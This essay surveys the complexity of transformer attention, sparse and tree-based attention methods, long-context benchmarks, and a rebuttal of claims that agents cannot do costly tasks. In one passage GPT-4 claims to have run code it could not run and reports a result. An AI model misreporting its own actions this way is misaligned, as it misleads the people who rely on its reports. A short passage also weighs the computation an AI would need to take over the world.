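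Alman and Song's bound applies only to algorithms with errors below 1/n², or 10⁻¹² at a million tokens. The 16-bit numbers that models commonly use are accurate to only about one part in a thousand, and the bound did not rule out faster algorithms with errors that large. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) largely rules these out. It proves that under SETH, for entries and head dimensions of the same order as in Alman and Song's bound, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee any fixed nontrivial accuracy for every output on every input.

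The dependence on head dimension is harder to interpret. The theorems rule out n^1.9 time when the head dimension is a large enough multiple of log n, but they don't specify how large. At a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so a head dimension of 128 is about 6.4 times as large, and nobody knows whether that is enough. Real models also keep the head dimension fixed as the text gets longer. In that case, Gupta and colleagues' algorithm is formally subquadratic but saves almost no time.

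SETH may be false. *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (2018) called it a weak basis for confidence because it concerns a series of problems that each have a known algorithm faster than exhaustive search. If OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is correct, SETH is also false.

The orthogonal vectors conjecture could still hold if a fast SAT algorithm refuted SETH, because such an algorithm can exploit the structure of a formula, and the vectors in the general problem need not come from a formula. Alman and Yu's theorems follow from either conjecture, and Duman Keles and colleagues also start from orthogonal vectors. Saha and colleagues' bound for short vectors needs only the three-list version. Alman and Song, Gupta and colleagues, and *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* state their main bounds under SETH, so someone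 would have to check whether the weaker conjecture is enough for each proof.

Even if all the conjectures hold, these theorems cover only the worst case, and Duman Keles and colleagues leave average-case inputs as an open problem. Attention is easy to approximate in two common situations. If a head spreads its attention almost evenly, a random sample of 10,000 tokens estimates the average value to within about 1 percent of the values' spread, however long the text is. If a few keys have much higher scores than the rest, the head can ignore the others once it has found those few. Inputs are hard when an important key looks like all the others until the head makes the full comparison, as in the orthogonal vectors problem, where a single shared 1 can determine whether two vectors are orthogonal.

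Ordinary text probably contains few such cases. It has names, topics and repeated phrases, so a rough description of a passage often shows whether it is relevant. A method that uses these clues can work well on most text and still fail on an input designed to defeat it. Alman and Yu acknowledge that many fast methods run in nearly linear time on structured inputs, but say that these methods usually lose some accuracy or that their gains don't appear to carry over to large inputs.

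The bounds apply to the total time a model takes, not to a single pass, so reasoning steps also change what the bounds rule out. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that recurrent networks do a constant amount of computation per step. A recurrent model that reads n tokens and writes T more therefore takes time proportional to n + T, which is truly subquadratic unless T grows almost as fast as n². If each written token can attend to the whole context, which takes time proportional to n, a chain of about n tokens already provides about n² steps.

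A longer chain of reasoning gives a recurrent model more time to compute but not more memory, so if the model has dropped a document from its summary, it still has to reread that document to compare it with another.

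## Sparse attention at a million tokens and beyond

The lower bounds on attention apply to algorithms that must work on every possible input, but developers only need a method that works on the text people give to models. Several developers now use sparse attention in place of dense attention, and context windows of a million tokens have become common. How much longer context windows can get depends on whether a method only reduces the quadratic computation by a constant factor or makes it grow more slowly with length.

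If a method cuts the work of attention by a factor of 100 at every length, doubling the prompt still quadruples the work, so the same amount of computation handles a prompt only ten times as long. With a method whose work grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the prompt length, the gain in length keeps growing as the computation increases, but the method may be slower than the first at every length anyone uses.

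Operations and memory traffic should also be counted separately, because sparse attention reduces them by different amounts. FlashAttention, a widely used program for dense attention, makes all the same comparisons as a standard implementation but runs much faster because it never writes the full table of scores to the graphics processor's main memory.

### How DeepSeek's indexer works

The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention in 2025. An indexer, a small and cheap version of attention, scores all the earlier tokens, and full attention then runs only on the ones with the highest scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation of models, adds a step that first compresses the text. In the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a layer of this kind works as follows:

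1. It compresses every four tokens into one entry of 512 numbers, which serves as both key and value. It also computes an indexer key of 128 numbers for each entry.
2. For a new token, it computes 64 indexer queries q₁ to q₆₄, also of 128 numbers each, and 64 weights w₁ to w₆₄.
3. It gives every earlier entry, with indexer key k, the score w₁·ReLU(q₁·k) + … + w₆₄·ReLU(q₆₄·k).
4. It keeps the 512 entries with the highest scores, which represent 2,048 tokens.
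5. It runs full attention on these entries and on the latest 128 tokens, which it stores uncompressed.

Scoring one entry takes 64 × 128 × 2 = 16,384 operations, an eighth of what full attention would need for it, and the indexer uses four-bit numbers, which take less time to process. Steps 4 and 5 take the same number of operations however long the text is, but step 3 takes more as the text grows. At a million tokens, the indexer takes 4.1 billion operations to score 250,000 entries, while full attention on the selected entries takes only 84 million. The two are equal at about 20,000 tokens, and the indexer's share of the work keeps growing beyond that.

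Over a whole prompt, the indexer performs about 2,048n² operations per layer. Dense attention with the same heads and no compression would perform 65,536n², which is 32 times as many, but the indexer's operation count still grows quadratically.

Layers of this type alternate with layers that compress every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. The compute for this attention also grows quadratically with context length, but with an even smaller constant.

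The indexer has to learn which tokens matter. DeepSeek first trained V4-Flash on a trillion tokens with dense attention, then trained the indexer in a short separate stage, and used sparse attention for the rest of training.

### The cache at a million tokens

V4-Flash's KV cache takes about 3.4 gigabytes for a million tokens, calculated from the model's published dimensions. Each cache entry holds 512 numbers, of which 64 take two bytes each and 448 take one, for a total of 576 bytes. In a layer with an indexer, each entry covers four tokens and has an additional 64-byte indexer key, so the layer stores 160 bytes per token. A layer that compresses 128 tokens into one entry stores 4.5 bytes per token. Of the model's 43 layers, two attend only to recent tokens and the other 41 alternate between these two types, which brings the total to about 3,400 bytes per token.

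| Model | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 516 GB |
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 48 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.4 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 GB |

The figures for V1 and V3.2 follow from ratios DeepSeek reports. These figures compare only compute per token, because the oldest models could not process a million tokens.

Generation also needs to read only part of the cache. For each new token, an indexer layer of V4-Flash reads 16 megabytes of indexer keys and only 0.3 megabytes of selected entries. Over all layers, the model reads roughly 0.43 gigabytes per token, compared with 516 gigabytes for a model like Llama 3 405B at the same context length. The whole cache still has to stay in storage, because a later token may need different entries.

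DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10 percent of the operations per token and 7 percent of the cache that V3.2 needs. For the larger V4-Pro, its estimates are 27 and 10 percent. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so these savings come on top of the earlier ones.

The report on the next model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes storage and data transfer as increasingly prominent bottlenecks now that sparse attention has reduced the amount of computation. V4.1-Flash stores most of its cache as four-bit numbers, and groups of layers share one cache. Some layers also reuse the positions an earlier layer selected. In the second half of the network, the first indexer scans the entire context and picks 2,048 blocks of eight positions, and later indexers search only those 16,384 positions.

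With these changes, the operations per generated token rise by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, in a count that gives less weight to operations on lower-precision numbers. But some indexers still scan the whole context. If the extra quarter grows in proportion to the context, it will equal the rest of the computation at about four million tokens and two and a half times the rest at ten million.

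### A return to dense attention

Linear attention could save more compute, because its running summary of the context stays the same size as the context grows. Many models are now hybrids of linear and dense attention. If one layer in four is dense, the quadratic term shrinks by a factor of four, but at long enough contexts the dense layers still account for most of the compute.

The Chinese developer MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its large models of early 2025, but switched to dense attention in every layer of M2, released in October 2025. MiniMax said that the hybrid had matched dense attention on standard benchmarks, and that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning appeared only at larger scale. The software for linear attention was also less mature. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision storage and harder to combine with standard techniques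 such as reusing the cache of a repeated prompt.

These reasons concern quality and engineering at the time, and they don't show that hybrids must fail. Kimi-K3 and recent Qwen models are hybrids. MiniMax has since moved to sparse attention, with an indexer that selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens.

### Searching a tree

To change the growth rate, a method has to find the relevant tokens without scoring every token. Two designs from October 2026 do this by arranging the keys in a tree. The model compares each query with a few summaries at the top, then searches only the promising branches.

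The first comes from the AI company Zyphra. Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, group consecutive tokens into chunks, chunks into larger chunks, and so on. The summary of a chunk has to predict how much attention a query q would give to all its keys together. Before normalisation, the logarithm of that amount is

F(q) = log Σ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

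where the sum runs over the keys kⱼ in the chunk and d is the head dimension. F is a convex function, so a tangent plane that touches it at one reference query never rises above it anywhere else. The system stores a tangent for each of several learned reference queries and takes the highest value as its estimate. Each tangent consists of one compressed key and one extra number, which makes it as cheap to evaluate as an ordinary score.

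At each level, the query keeps the smallest set of chunks that together hold at least a share p of the estimated attention, and then scores their children. It follows fewer branches when it needs one fact than when it needs many parts of the text. The reference queries are the only new weights, fewer than 82,000 in a model with 35 billion. Lufkin and colleagues trained them on a billion tokens while the rest of the model stayed fixed.

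The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at up to 256,000 tokens. With p at 0.95, a six-level tree scored within the noise of dense attention on mathematics, coding and most long-context tests. On RULER, a set of 13 artificial retrieval and counting tasks, it scored 93.3 percent, compared with 96.0 percent for dense attention, while attending to between 1 and 6 percent of the tokens. Retrieval scores fell more in a second model, which does not encode positions.

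The speed figures are forecasts from a model of the hardware, because Zyphra has not released optimised software for the method. In these forecasts, the method becomes faster than dense attention at 48,000 tokens and faster than MiniMax's sparse attention at 480,000. At a billion tokens, it would be about 400 times as fast as dense attention and 55 times as fast as MiniMax's method.

These forecasts assume a smaller tree than the one in the main accuracy tests. That tree has six levels, 16 reference queries and chunks of four, so it holds more than five compressed keys for every original key. The forecasts use one reference query, chunks of eight and p = 0.75, a combination that Lufkin and colleagues tested with two levels. A billion tokens would take five levels. If every level keeps 75 percent of the attention, two levels keep 56 percent and five keep 24 percent.

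This kind of pruning can severely reduce accuracy. With six levels and p = 0.7, the Qwen model solved 44 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for dense attention. Raising p as the tree deepens would prevent the loss, but the upper levels would then select nearly everything and the computation would become quadratic again. Lufkin and colleagues conclude that p has to vary with depth so that the share of attention left after all the levels falls no faster than the density of useful information in the text. In six novels of up to 256,000 tokens, the number of tokens that received most of the attention grew more slowly than the text, but nobody knows whether this continues up to a hundred million tokens.

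### Grouping by meaning

When keys are grouped into chunks of consecutive tokens, a single relevant key can be missed among irrelevant ones. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai et al., 2026), from ETH Zurich and the company Prefrontal AI, therefore groups keys by similarity. The method projects each key to 64 numbers and sorts every stretch of 512 tokens into 64 buckets of similar keys. For each new token, it scores the average of each bucket and selects the highest-scoring buckets until it has 4,096 keys. The token also attends to the first four tokens and the latest 512.

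The method has two versions. The flat version scores every bucket, which takes n/8 scores per token, so the total still grows quadratically with n. The tree version groups buckets into larger buckets, keeps the best 2,048 at each level and scores only the smaller buckets inside those, so the number of scores per token grows with log n.

Kubicek and colleagues found that in GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with sparse attention from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the indexer takes 98 percent of an attention layer's time on a ten-million-token prompt. The flat version made such a layer 22.7 times faster at that length and 3.5 times faster at one million tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, which uses dense attention in its global layers, the speedup at ten million tokens was 72.4-fold.

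Whole models speed up less, because their other layers take as long as before. On Nvidia H200 processors, the time until the first output token fell from 76 minutes to about 8 minutes for Qwen, and from 452 seconds to about 202 seconds for GLM. Both models generated each later token two to three times faster.

The headline results all come from the flat version. When the model generates tokens, the tree becomes faster than the flat version at a context of about five million tokens. When the model processes a prompt, the tree was still slightly slower at ten million tokens, and Kubicek and colleagues expect it to be faster only on longer prompts. They extrapolate a 90-fold advantage over GLM's own attention at 100 million tokens. The tree was also less accurate, scoring 55.8 percent with GLM on RULER at ten million tokens, while the flat version scored 66.8 percent and stayed within 4 points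 of the original model.

Each of those scores comes from 260 prompts, so chance can move it by about 3 points. The gap between the tree and the flat version is probably real, but the flat version's lead over dense attention with Qwen, 63.9 to 59.9, may be due to chance.

So far, the lower growth rate has increased speed only during generation, and only beyond about five million tokens. For reading prompts, a quadratic method with a small constant was still faster at ten million tokens, and with GLM it was also more accurate.

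### Subquadratic's disputed claim

Subquadratic, a company launched in May 2026, says it has solved the problem. In June, its *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) claimed that the computation required by its attention method grows only linearly with context length, and that at a million tokens the method needs 64.5 times less computation than dense attention. The model found a single planted fact in 98 percent of tests at 12 million tokens and scored 99.1 percent on RULER at 128,000 tokens.

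Subquadratic made larger claims in December, when it released a new model. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the model accepts four million tokens, scores 92.6 percent on RULER at that length and uses 575 times fewer operations per attention layer than dense attention. The company says that choosing the tokens and attending to them both take linear time, and it criticises DeepSeek's indexer as quadratic.

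Kubicek and colleagues wrote in October that current methods of choosing tokens either remain quadratic or lose accuracy at very long contexts. They compared their design with 19 others, but not with Subquadratic's. If the orthogonal vectors conjecture holds, a model that runs in linear time must fail on some inputs, though these may not resemble anything in RULER.

Outside checks have covered accuracy more than how computation grows with context length. Subquadratic says that Appen, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI, independently verified the June benchmark results. A benchmark score can confirm that a model finds facts in a long text, but it doesn't measure how much computation the model used. The claimed 56-fold speed-up at a million tokens is relative to FlashAttention-2, which is no longer the newest version. The announcement also doesn't name the open-weight model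 that Subquadratic started from, so outsiders can't compare the two models to measure any loss in quality from the conversion.

The published times are consistent with the claim but don't confirm it. Savant takes 10.28 seconds to produce its first token at a million tokens and 45.00 seconds at four million, or 4.4 times as long. A purely linear cost would make it 4 times as long. The times also fit a linear cost plus a quadratic one that makes up 3 percent of the total at one million tokens and 11 percent at four million.

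The flat version of Latent Sparse Attention behaves similarly. In GLM, its time to first token grows only 12-fold when the prompt grows tenfold, although its search is quadratic. Outsiders would need either the selection algorithm or measurements at much greater lengths to tell the two apart.

| Method | Scores needed to select tokens | Longest accuracy test | Basis of the speed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
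| DeepSeek-V4 | n/4 | 1 million | estimated operations |
| Latent Sparse Attention, flat | n/8 | 10 million | measured |
| Latent Sparse Attention, tree | proportional to log n | 10 million | measured to 10 million, then extrapolated |
| Zyphra's tree | grows more slowly than n | 256,000 | hardware model |
| Subquadratic | constant, according to the company | 12 million | company's counts and timings |

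The second column is per new token, in a layer that selects.

### How well models use long inputs

The best models can now easily find one fact planted in a long input, but questions that draw on the whole input remain hard. DeepSeek used MRCR and CorpusQA to test its V4 models and two competitors from early 2026 at a million tokens. In MRCR, a model must find one of several near-identical passages in a long conversation, and in CorpusQA it must answer questions about a large collection of documents.

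| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 37.5 | 15.5 |

Every model did worse on the collection of documents than on retrieval. Written reasoning had an even larger effect. With the same attention and the same window, V4-Flash answered about four times as many CorpusQA questions correctly when it could write out intermediate steps. Much of the apparent failure to read long texts therefore comes from having too few steps after reading, as the theory of chain of thought would suggest.

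Accuracy falls sharply beyond a million tokens. Kubicek and colleagues built PaperTrail, a test that hides invented facts in a large collection of recent scientific papers. The hardest questions require connecting facts from three or more papers. At ten million tokens, Qwen3.8-27B scored 19.8 percent with dense attention and 29.1 percent with the flat version of Latent Sparse Attention.

This length is far beyond what Qwen was made for, and the researchers had to extend its position encoding to reach it. Dense attention, which compares every pair of tokens, did no better there than sparse attention. Lufkin and colleagues suggest this may be because softmax attention spreads out as the text grows, until irrelevant tokens outweigh the relevant ones.

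The benchmarks may overstate how well sparse methods work. Lufkin and colleagues divided texts of about 64,000 tokens into 16-token chunks and measured how concentrated dense attention was. 90 percent of a typical head's attention went to 2.3 percent of the chunks on RULER, 11.7 percent on software engineering tasks, and 15 percent on novels. RULER's filler text has little to do with the answers, so a method can safely skip most of it. A method that passes RULER at four million tokens could still miss much of what matters in a code base of that size.

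Savant performs respectably on ordinary work, according to Subquadratic's own results. It scored 84.5 percent on a test of reasoning over several documents, compared with 82.2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 84.2 for GPT-6 Luna. It trailed Sonnet on a financial test, 52.2 to 64.8, and on software engineering, 66.4 to 71.0. The company lists no competitor's score for RULER at four million tokens.

### A wager on the transformer

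Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet on whether something will replace the transformer. Frankle wagered that on 1 January 2027 a "transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most benchmarks in natural language processing. Rush, whose research includes state-space models, took the other side.

Frankle was well ahead when Subquadratic released Savant, 30 days before the deadline. *DeepSeek-V4* says its models keep the transformer architecture, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also describes its model as a transformer. Savant uses a form of attention too, and Subquadratic doesn't claim that it leads on general benchmarks. OpenAI's Astra reportedly repeats some of its layers, which doesn't replace attention.

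Rush's best argument would be that hybrid models are not "transformer-like". Some hybrids use linear attention or a state-space layer instead of dense attention in most of the network, and the leading closed laboratories publish too little for anyone to rule out that their models do the same. Frankle almost certainly wins if hybrids count as transformers; otherwise the outcome depends on the undisclosed designs of those laboratories' models.

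## The claim that agents cannot do tasks costlier than one pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, also use the quadratic complexity of attention to argue that some tasks are beyond language models altogether. They argue that a model performs a limited number of operations on any given input, so it cannot carry out a task that needs more, or check whether someone else has done it correctly. They extend this to agents, systems in which a language model takes actions such as booking travel or filing taxes with little human involvement.

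The paper reached a wide audience when Wired featured it in January 2026. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, wrote it with his son Varin. Landymore notes in *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* that the paper has not been peer reviewed. He also quotes Vishal Sikka as saying of agents that there is "no way they can be reliable".

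### Theorem 1 and its examples

Sikka and Sikka treat the number of operations in attention, which is on the order of N²d for N tokens and a model of width d, as the number for the whole model. They report that the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct always performs 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt is about renewable energy or an equation.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a prompt of N tokens that contains a computational task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is less than N. Given such a prompt, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They count a correct answer as a hallucination too if the model reached it without properly carrying out the task. The paper gives three examples:

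- **Listing strings.** The task is to list every string of k tokens that a set of n tokens allows. There are nᵏ of them.
- **Multiplying matrices.** The standard method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices.
- **Agents that act or check other agents' work.** The main case is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, an agent would have to compare it with about 10¹⁷ others.

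The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem states that giving a computer sufficiently more time lets it solve some problems it could not solve before. The usual proof of the theorem constructs a problem whose input is the text of a program. The task is to run that program on its own text for a set number of steps and give the opposite of its answer. Any program that always finishes within that number of steps gives the wrong answer for its own text, but a slower program can get every case right.

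This shows that hard problems exist, but not that multiplying matrices or planning routes is one of them. A task with complexity O(n³) is not necessarily hard, because O gives only an upper bound, and adding two numbers is also O(n³). The time hierarchy theorem is also a worst-case result, whereas Theorem 1 predicts a hallucination every time. A model can also decline to answer, which takes very little computation. Landymore reports that OpenAI researchers made this point about hallucinations in general.

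### Operations in one pass and in many

The N²d figure is for one forward pass over the prompt. Generating an answer of T tokens takes T passes, and T can be far larger than N. For example, a 17-token question can lead to a million tokens of reasoning. Theorem 1 does not account for T.

For short prompts, the formula also leaves out nearly all the arithmetic. The small Llama's vectors have 3,072 numbers, so N²d is about 890,000 for 17 tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the operation count that Sikka and Sikka report. Their count equals 6.4 billion operations per token, or two for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights, which is the usual amount for a short context.

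Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices takes a million multiplications and almost as many additions. The small Llama performs about 3,200 times as many operations for a single token. The answer has 10,000 entries, so writing it takes at least 10,000 tokens and 6.4 × 10¹³ operations, 32 million times as many as the multiplication takes. For n × n matrices, the multiplication takes about 2n³ operations, and the model performs at least 6.4 billion × n² operations while writing the n² entries. The multiplication takes more operations than the model performs only when n exceeds 3.2 billion.

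Even the paper's own bound for a single pass does not rule out multiplying the matrices. Two n × n matrices take up at least 2n² tokens of the prompt, so N²d is at least 4n⁴d, which is always more than n³. Sikka and Sikka predict failure when n exceeds the model's vocabulary size, but vocabulary size doesn't appear in their formula. With Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each matrix would also have more than 16 billion entries, far too many for any current context window.

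A model can have enough operations to multiply the matrices without having learned how. Jonathan Marcus, who made a similar argument in a 2023 post, *LLMs and computation complexity*, asked GPT-4 to square a 3 × 3 matrix. It worked through the standard method when it could write out the steps, but got every entry wrong when it had to answer directly. Marcus concluded that it had not done enough computation. But the task takes only 27 multiplications, a tiny fraction of what even the small Llama does for one token, so the failure was not due to a shortage of arithmetic operations. A reader objected in the comments that a larger model could do the calculation in one pass, and Marcus agreed that his limit was not fundamental.

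Another of his examples better illustrates what a single pass cannot do. SHA-1 is a function that scrambles a text into 160 bits, and Marcus asked what a model would need to apply it 500 times in a row and give the result immediately. Each application has 80 rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before, so the whole task takes 40,000 rounds in sequence. The total is only about half a million operations. The obstacle is the number of dependent steps, which N²d does not measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound on the serial depth of the largest Gemma 3 model is 11,662, and nobody knows a shortcut through the rounds, so a model that shallow almost certainly cannot give the answer in one pass unless it has memorised it.

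### Brute force is not a lower bound

The figure of 10¹⁷ routes comes from counting every possible order. With the starting city fixed, the other 19 can follow in 19! orders, and since direction doesn't matter, half of these are duplicates. That leaves 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. But trying them all is only one method, and a poor one. Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster exact method in 1962:

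1. For each single city, record its distance from the start.
2. For each larger set of cities, and each city in it, find the shortest path that begins at the start, visits the whole set and ends at that city. To do this, try every possible second-to-last city and add the final leg to the length already recorded for the smaller set.
3. Once the set contains all the cities, add the leg back to the start and choose the shortest total.

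If two paths have visited the same cities and ended in the same place, they have the same options from there on, so the longer one can be dropped. With n cities, there are at most n × 2ⁿ lengths to record and n options to try for each, so the search takes at most n²2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities, that is about 4.2 × 10⁸ steps, while the number of routes is about 145 million times larger. At two operations per step, the search takes about an eighth of the arithmetic that the small Llama performs for one token.

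Sikka and Sikka do stipulate that the check must use no precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations. Held and Karp's method uses none of these.

Marcus made the same mistake with a smaller problem, finding four numbers in a list that add up to a target. He said this takes n⁴ steps, which is roughly the number needed to try every combination. A faster method stores the sum of every pair and looks for two sums that together make the target, which takes about n² steps. His list had 50 numbers, so there are 230,300 combinations of four but only 1,225 pairs.

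### Checking is often cheaper

The paper also claims that verifying an answer is often harder than finding it. Verifying a shortest route can't be much harder than finding one, because anyone who can find the shortest route can compare its length with that of the proposed route. For many other tasks, verifying an answer takes far less computation than finding it, as *Automation and Validation* (2025) points out. The post adds that an AI that is right 90 percent of the time could be very valuable if its users could identify which answers were wrong.

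Matrix multiplication, the paper's example of a cubic task, has a quick check that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. Suppose an agent claims that C is the product of A and B, and all the entries are whole numbers. The checker picks a vector r of random whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. For 100 × 100 matrices, this takes 30,000 multiplications instead of a million, and the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most one in a million. The number of multiplications grows as n², so a cubic task can sometimes be checked in less than cubic time.

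### What a program changes

Held and Karp's method for 20 cities, written out at one token per step, would fill a million-token context about 400 times. An agent can instead write a program of a few dozen lines, run it and read the result. An ordinary processor can complete 4 × 10⁸ simple steps in about a second, and the model's N²d doesn't limit how long the program runs. The model still has to write the program correctly, but the same program works for 10 cities or 20.

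Vishal Sikka accepts this, and told Wired that the paper is about a "pure LLM" and that components built around a model can overcome its limitations. The paper also says that several models working together can do more than one. These concessions exempt most practical agents, because they can typically run code, even though Theorem 1 explicitly names agents. ServiceNow, which sells automation agents, similarly said that the paper's conclusions do not apply to its products because they rely less on a language model, according to *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*.

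Programs are also much faster than written reasoning. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found that models took 10,000 to 350,000 times as long as conventional programs on formal tasks and were far less reliable. Accuracy was lower when reasoning was longer, which the paper interprets as evidence that extra reasoning time is unlikely to help. But harder tasks would produce both longer reasoning and more failures even if the extra time did help.

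*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post by eggsyntax, points out that a model needs many forward passes to describe a tool call and read the response. This overhead matters little if one call hands over a large computation, but it could make a task that needs thousands of small calls very slow.

Developers also need to check that the program ran. When Marcus gave GPT-4 his four-number problem, it wrote code, claimed to have run it and gave a correct answer. A reader then pointed out that this version of GPT-4 could not run code, and the program found a different solution when Marcus ran it. GPT-4's answer may have been luck, because his list contained 50 numbers between 1 and 100. After any three choices, the fourth number needed would be on the list about half the time if it was in that range.

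### Reasoning models and their budgets

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit. They argue that a single reasoning step may need more computation than one pass provides, and that token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. They support this with a puzzle study by Apple researchers.

The first argument would work only if the step could not be broken into smaller ones. Computers run every program as a series of very simple operations, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve every problem in P with polynomially many written steps.

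Token limits are a more serious constraint. At one token per multiplication, even multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices takes a million tokens. A model that has to do everything in text will run out of context on many tasks that a small program could finish in a second. But these limits depend on the developer's budget and the available hardware, not on the time hierarchy theorem.

Tasks with exponentially long outputs remain out of reach. A vocabulary of two tokens gives about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 tokens, and a model writing 100 tokens per second would take 14,000 years to list them all. If each string were 100 tokens long, no computer could finish the list. However, Sikka and Sikka also include the question of how many such strings there are, which can be answered with a single formula, nᵏ, where n is the vocabulary size and k is the string length.

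Proving that a solution is optimal can also take impossibly long in the worst case. Held and Karp's method for finding the shortest route through a set of cities needs about 4 × 10²¹ steps for 60 cities, or 130,000 years at a billion steps per second. Like exam timetabling, this problem is NP-hard, so the limit applies to every computer program and is no reason to trust agents less than other methods of solving it. Some very large cases can still be solved, as in 2006, when the program Concorde established the shortest route through 85,900 points.

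### From fixed computation to forecasts

Marcus thought that to take over the world, an AI would need to do very large computations, such as predicting markets or working out how proteins fold, and that neither bigger models nor written reasoning would make these feasible. He therefore "mildly" lowered his estimate of the chance of near-term catastrophe.

He made an exception for code, which he said could solve problems of any difficulty. In a footnote, he considered models that call other programs or start copies of themselves, but expected this to require a major redesign. A commenter replied that such systems already existed, and running code has since become a standard ability of agents. His prediction that no language model could beat the chess program Stockfish has the same weakness, because an agent that can run programs can run Stockfish. If agents can use tools, the fixed amount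 of computation per token gives little reason to lower the estimate.

Eggsyntax asks a broader question in a post, whether language models can reason carefully, step by step, in situations unlike those in their training data. If they cannot, and tools do not make up for it, dangerous AI needs at least one more breakthrough. If they can, scaling up existing methods might soon produce systems that do the work of AI researchers. Eggsyntax explicitly separates this question from what a model can do in one forward pass, and relies on experiments in which models failed at stacking blocks, scheduling and visual puzzles. A commenter found that some scheduling problems in one benchmark had no valid solution, which weakens that part of the evidence.

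In June 2024, eggsyntax gave a 65 percent chance that the existing architecture, with tools, would improve enough to do original AI research. Four months later, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) argued that new results from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, should make people think LLMs are more likely to be capable of general reasoning and shorten their timelines. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on the original set of visual puzzles, so those are no longer an obstacle either.

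*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* argues that complexity is better evidence about efficiency than about impossibility. It describes an imaginary world whose technology companies sort lists by inserting one item at a time. Sceptics keep predicting that this method will fail beyond some length, and they are wrong each time because it works at any length. But sorting a billion items this way takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons on average, while a good algorithm needs around 3 × 10¹⁰. The sceptics would have been right if they had said that the amount of computation required would eventually stop progress.

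If language models are similarly inefficient, progress could stall before they become fully general. Commenters on the post replied that models only need to outperform people at an affordable price, or become good enough at research to help remove their own remaining flaws, even if their methods aren't the most efficient. How soon that happens depends on what useful tasks cost and how quickly the cost falls.

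## Puzzle experiments with ever longer solutions

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the puzzle study that Sikka and Sikka cite, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. Every model failed completely beyond some size. They suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Chain-of-thought theory helps to check this because it indicates how much written work each puzzle needs.

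In the Tower of Hanoi, k disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move them all to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The solver has to move the other k − 1 disks out of the way before moving the largest, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so k disks take 2ᵏ − 1 moves.

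The rule for choosing moves in the Tower of Hanoi stays simple as disks are added. Every odd-numbered move shifts the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and every even-numbered move is the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A puzzle with twenty disks takes over a million moves, but each move is no harder to find than in a puzzle with three disks.

Checker Jumping requires swapping red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

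Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, k disks | 2ᵏ − 1 moves | 7 to 9 disks |
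| Checker Jumping, k of each colour | (k + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, k pairs | roughly proportional to k | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World, k blocks | roughly proportional to k | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

On small puzzles, models did as well or better without a chain of thought. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles and delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

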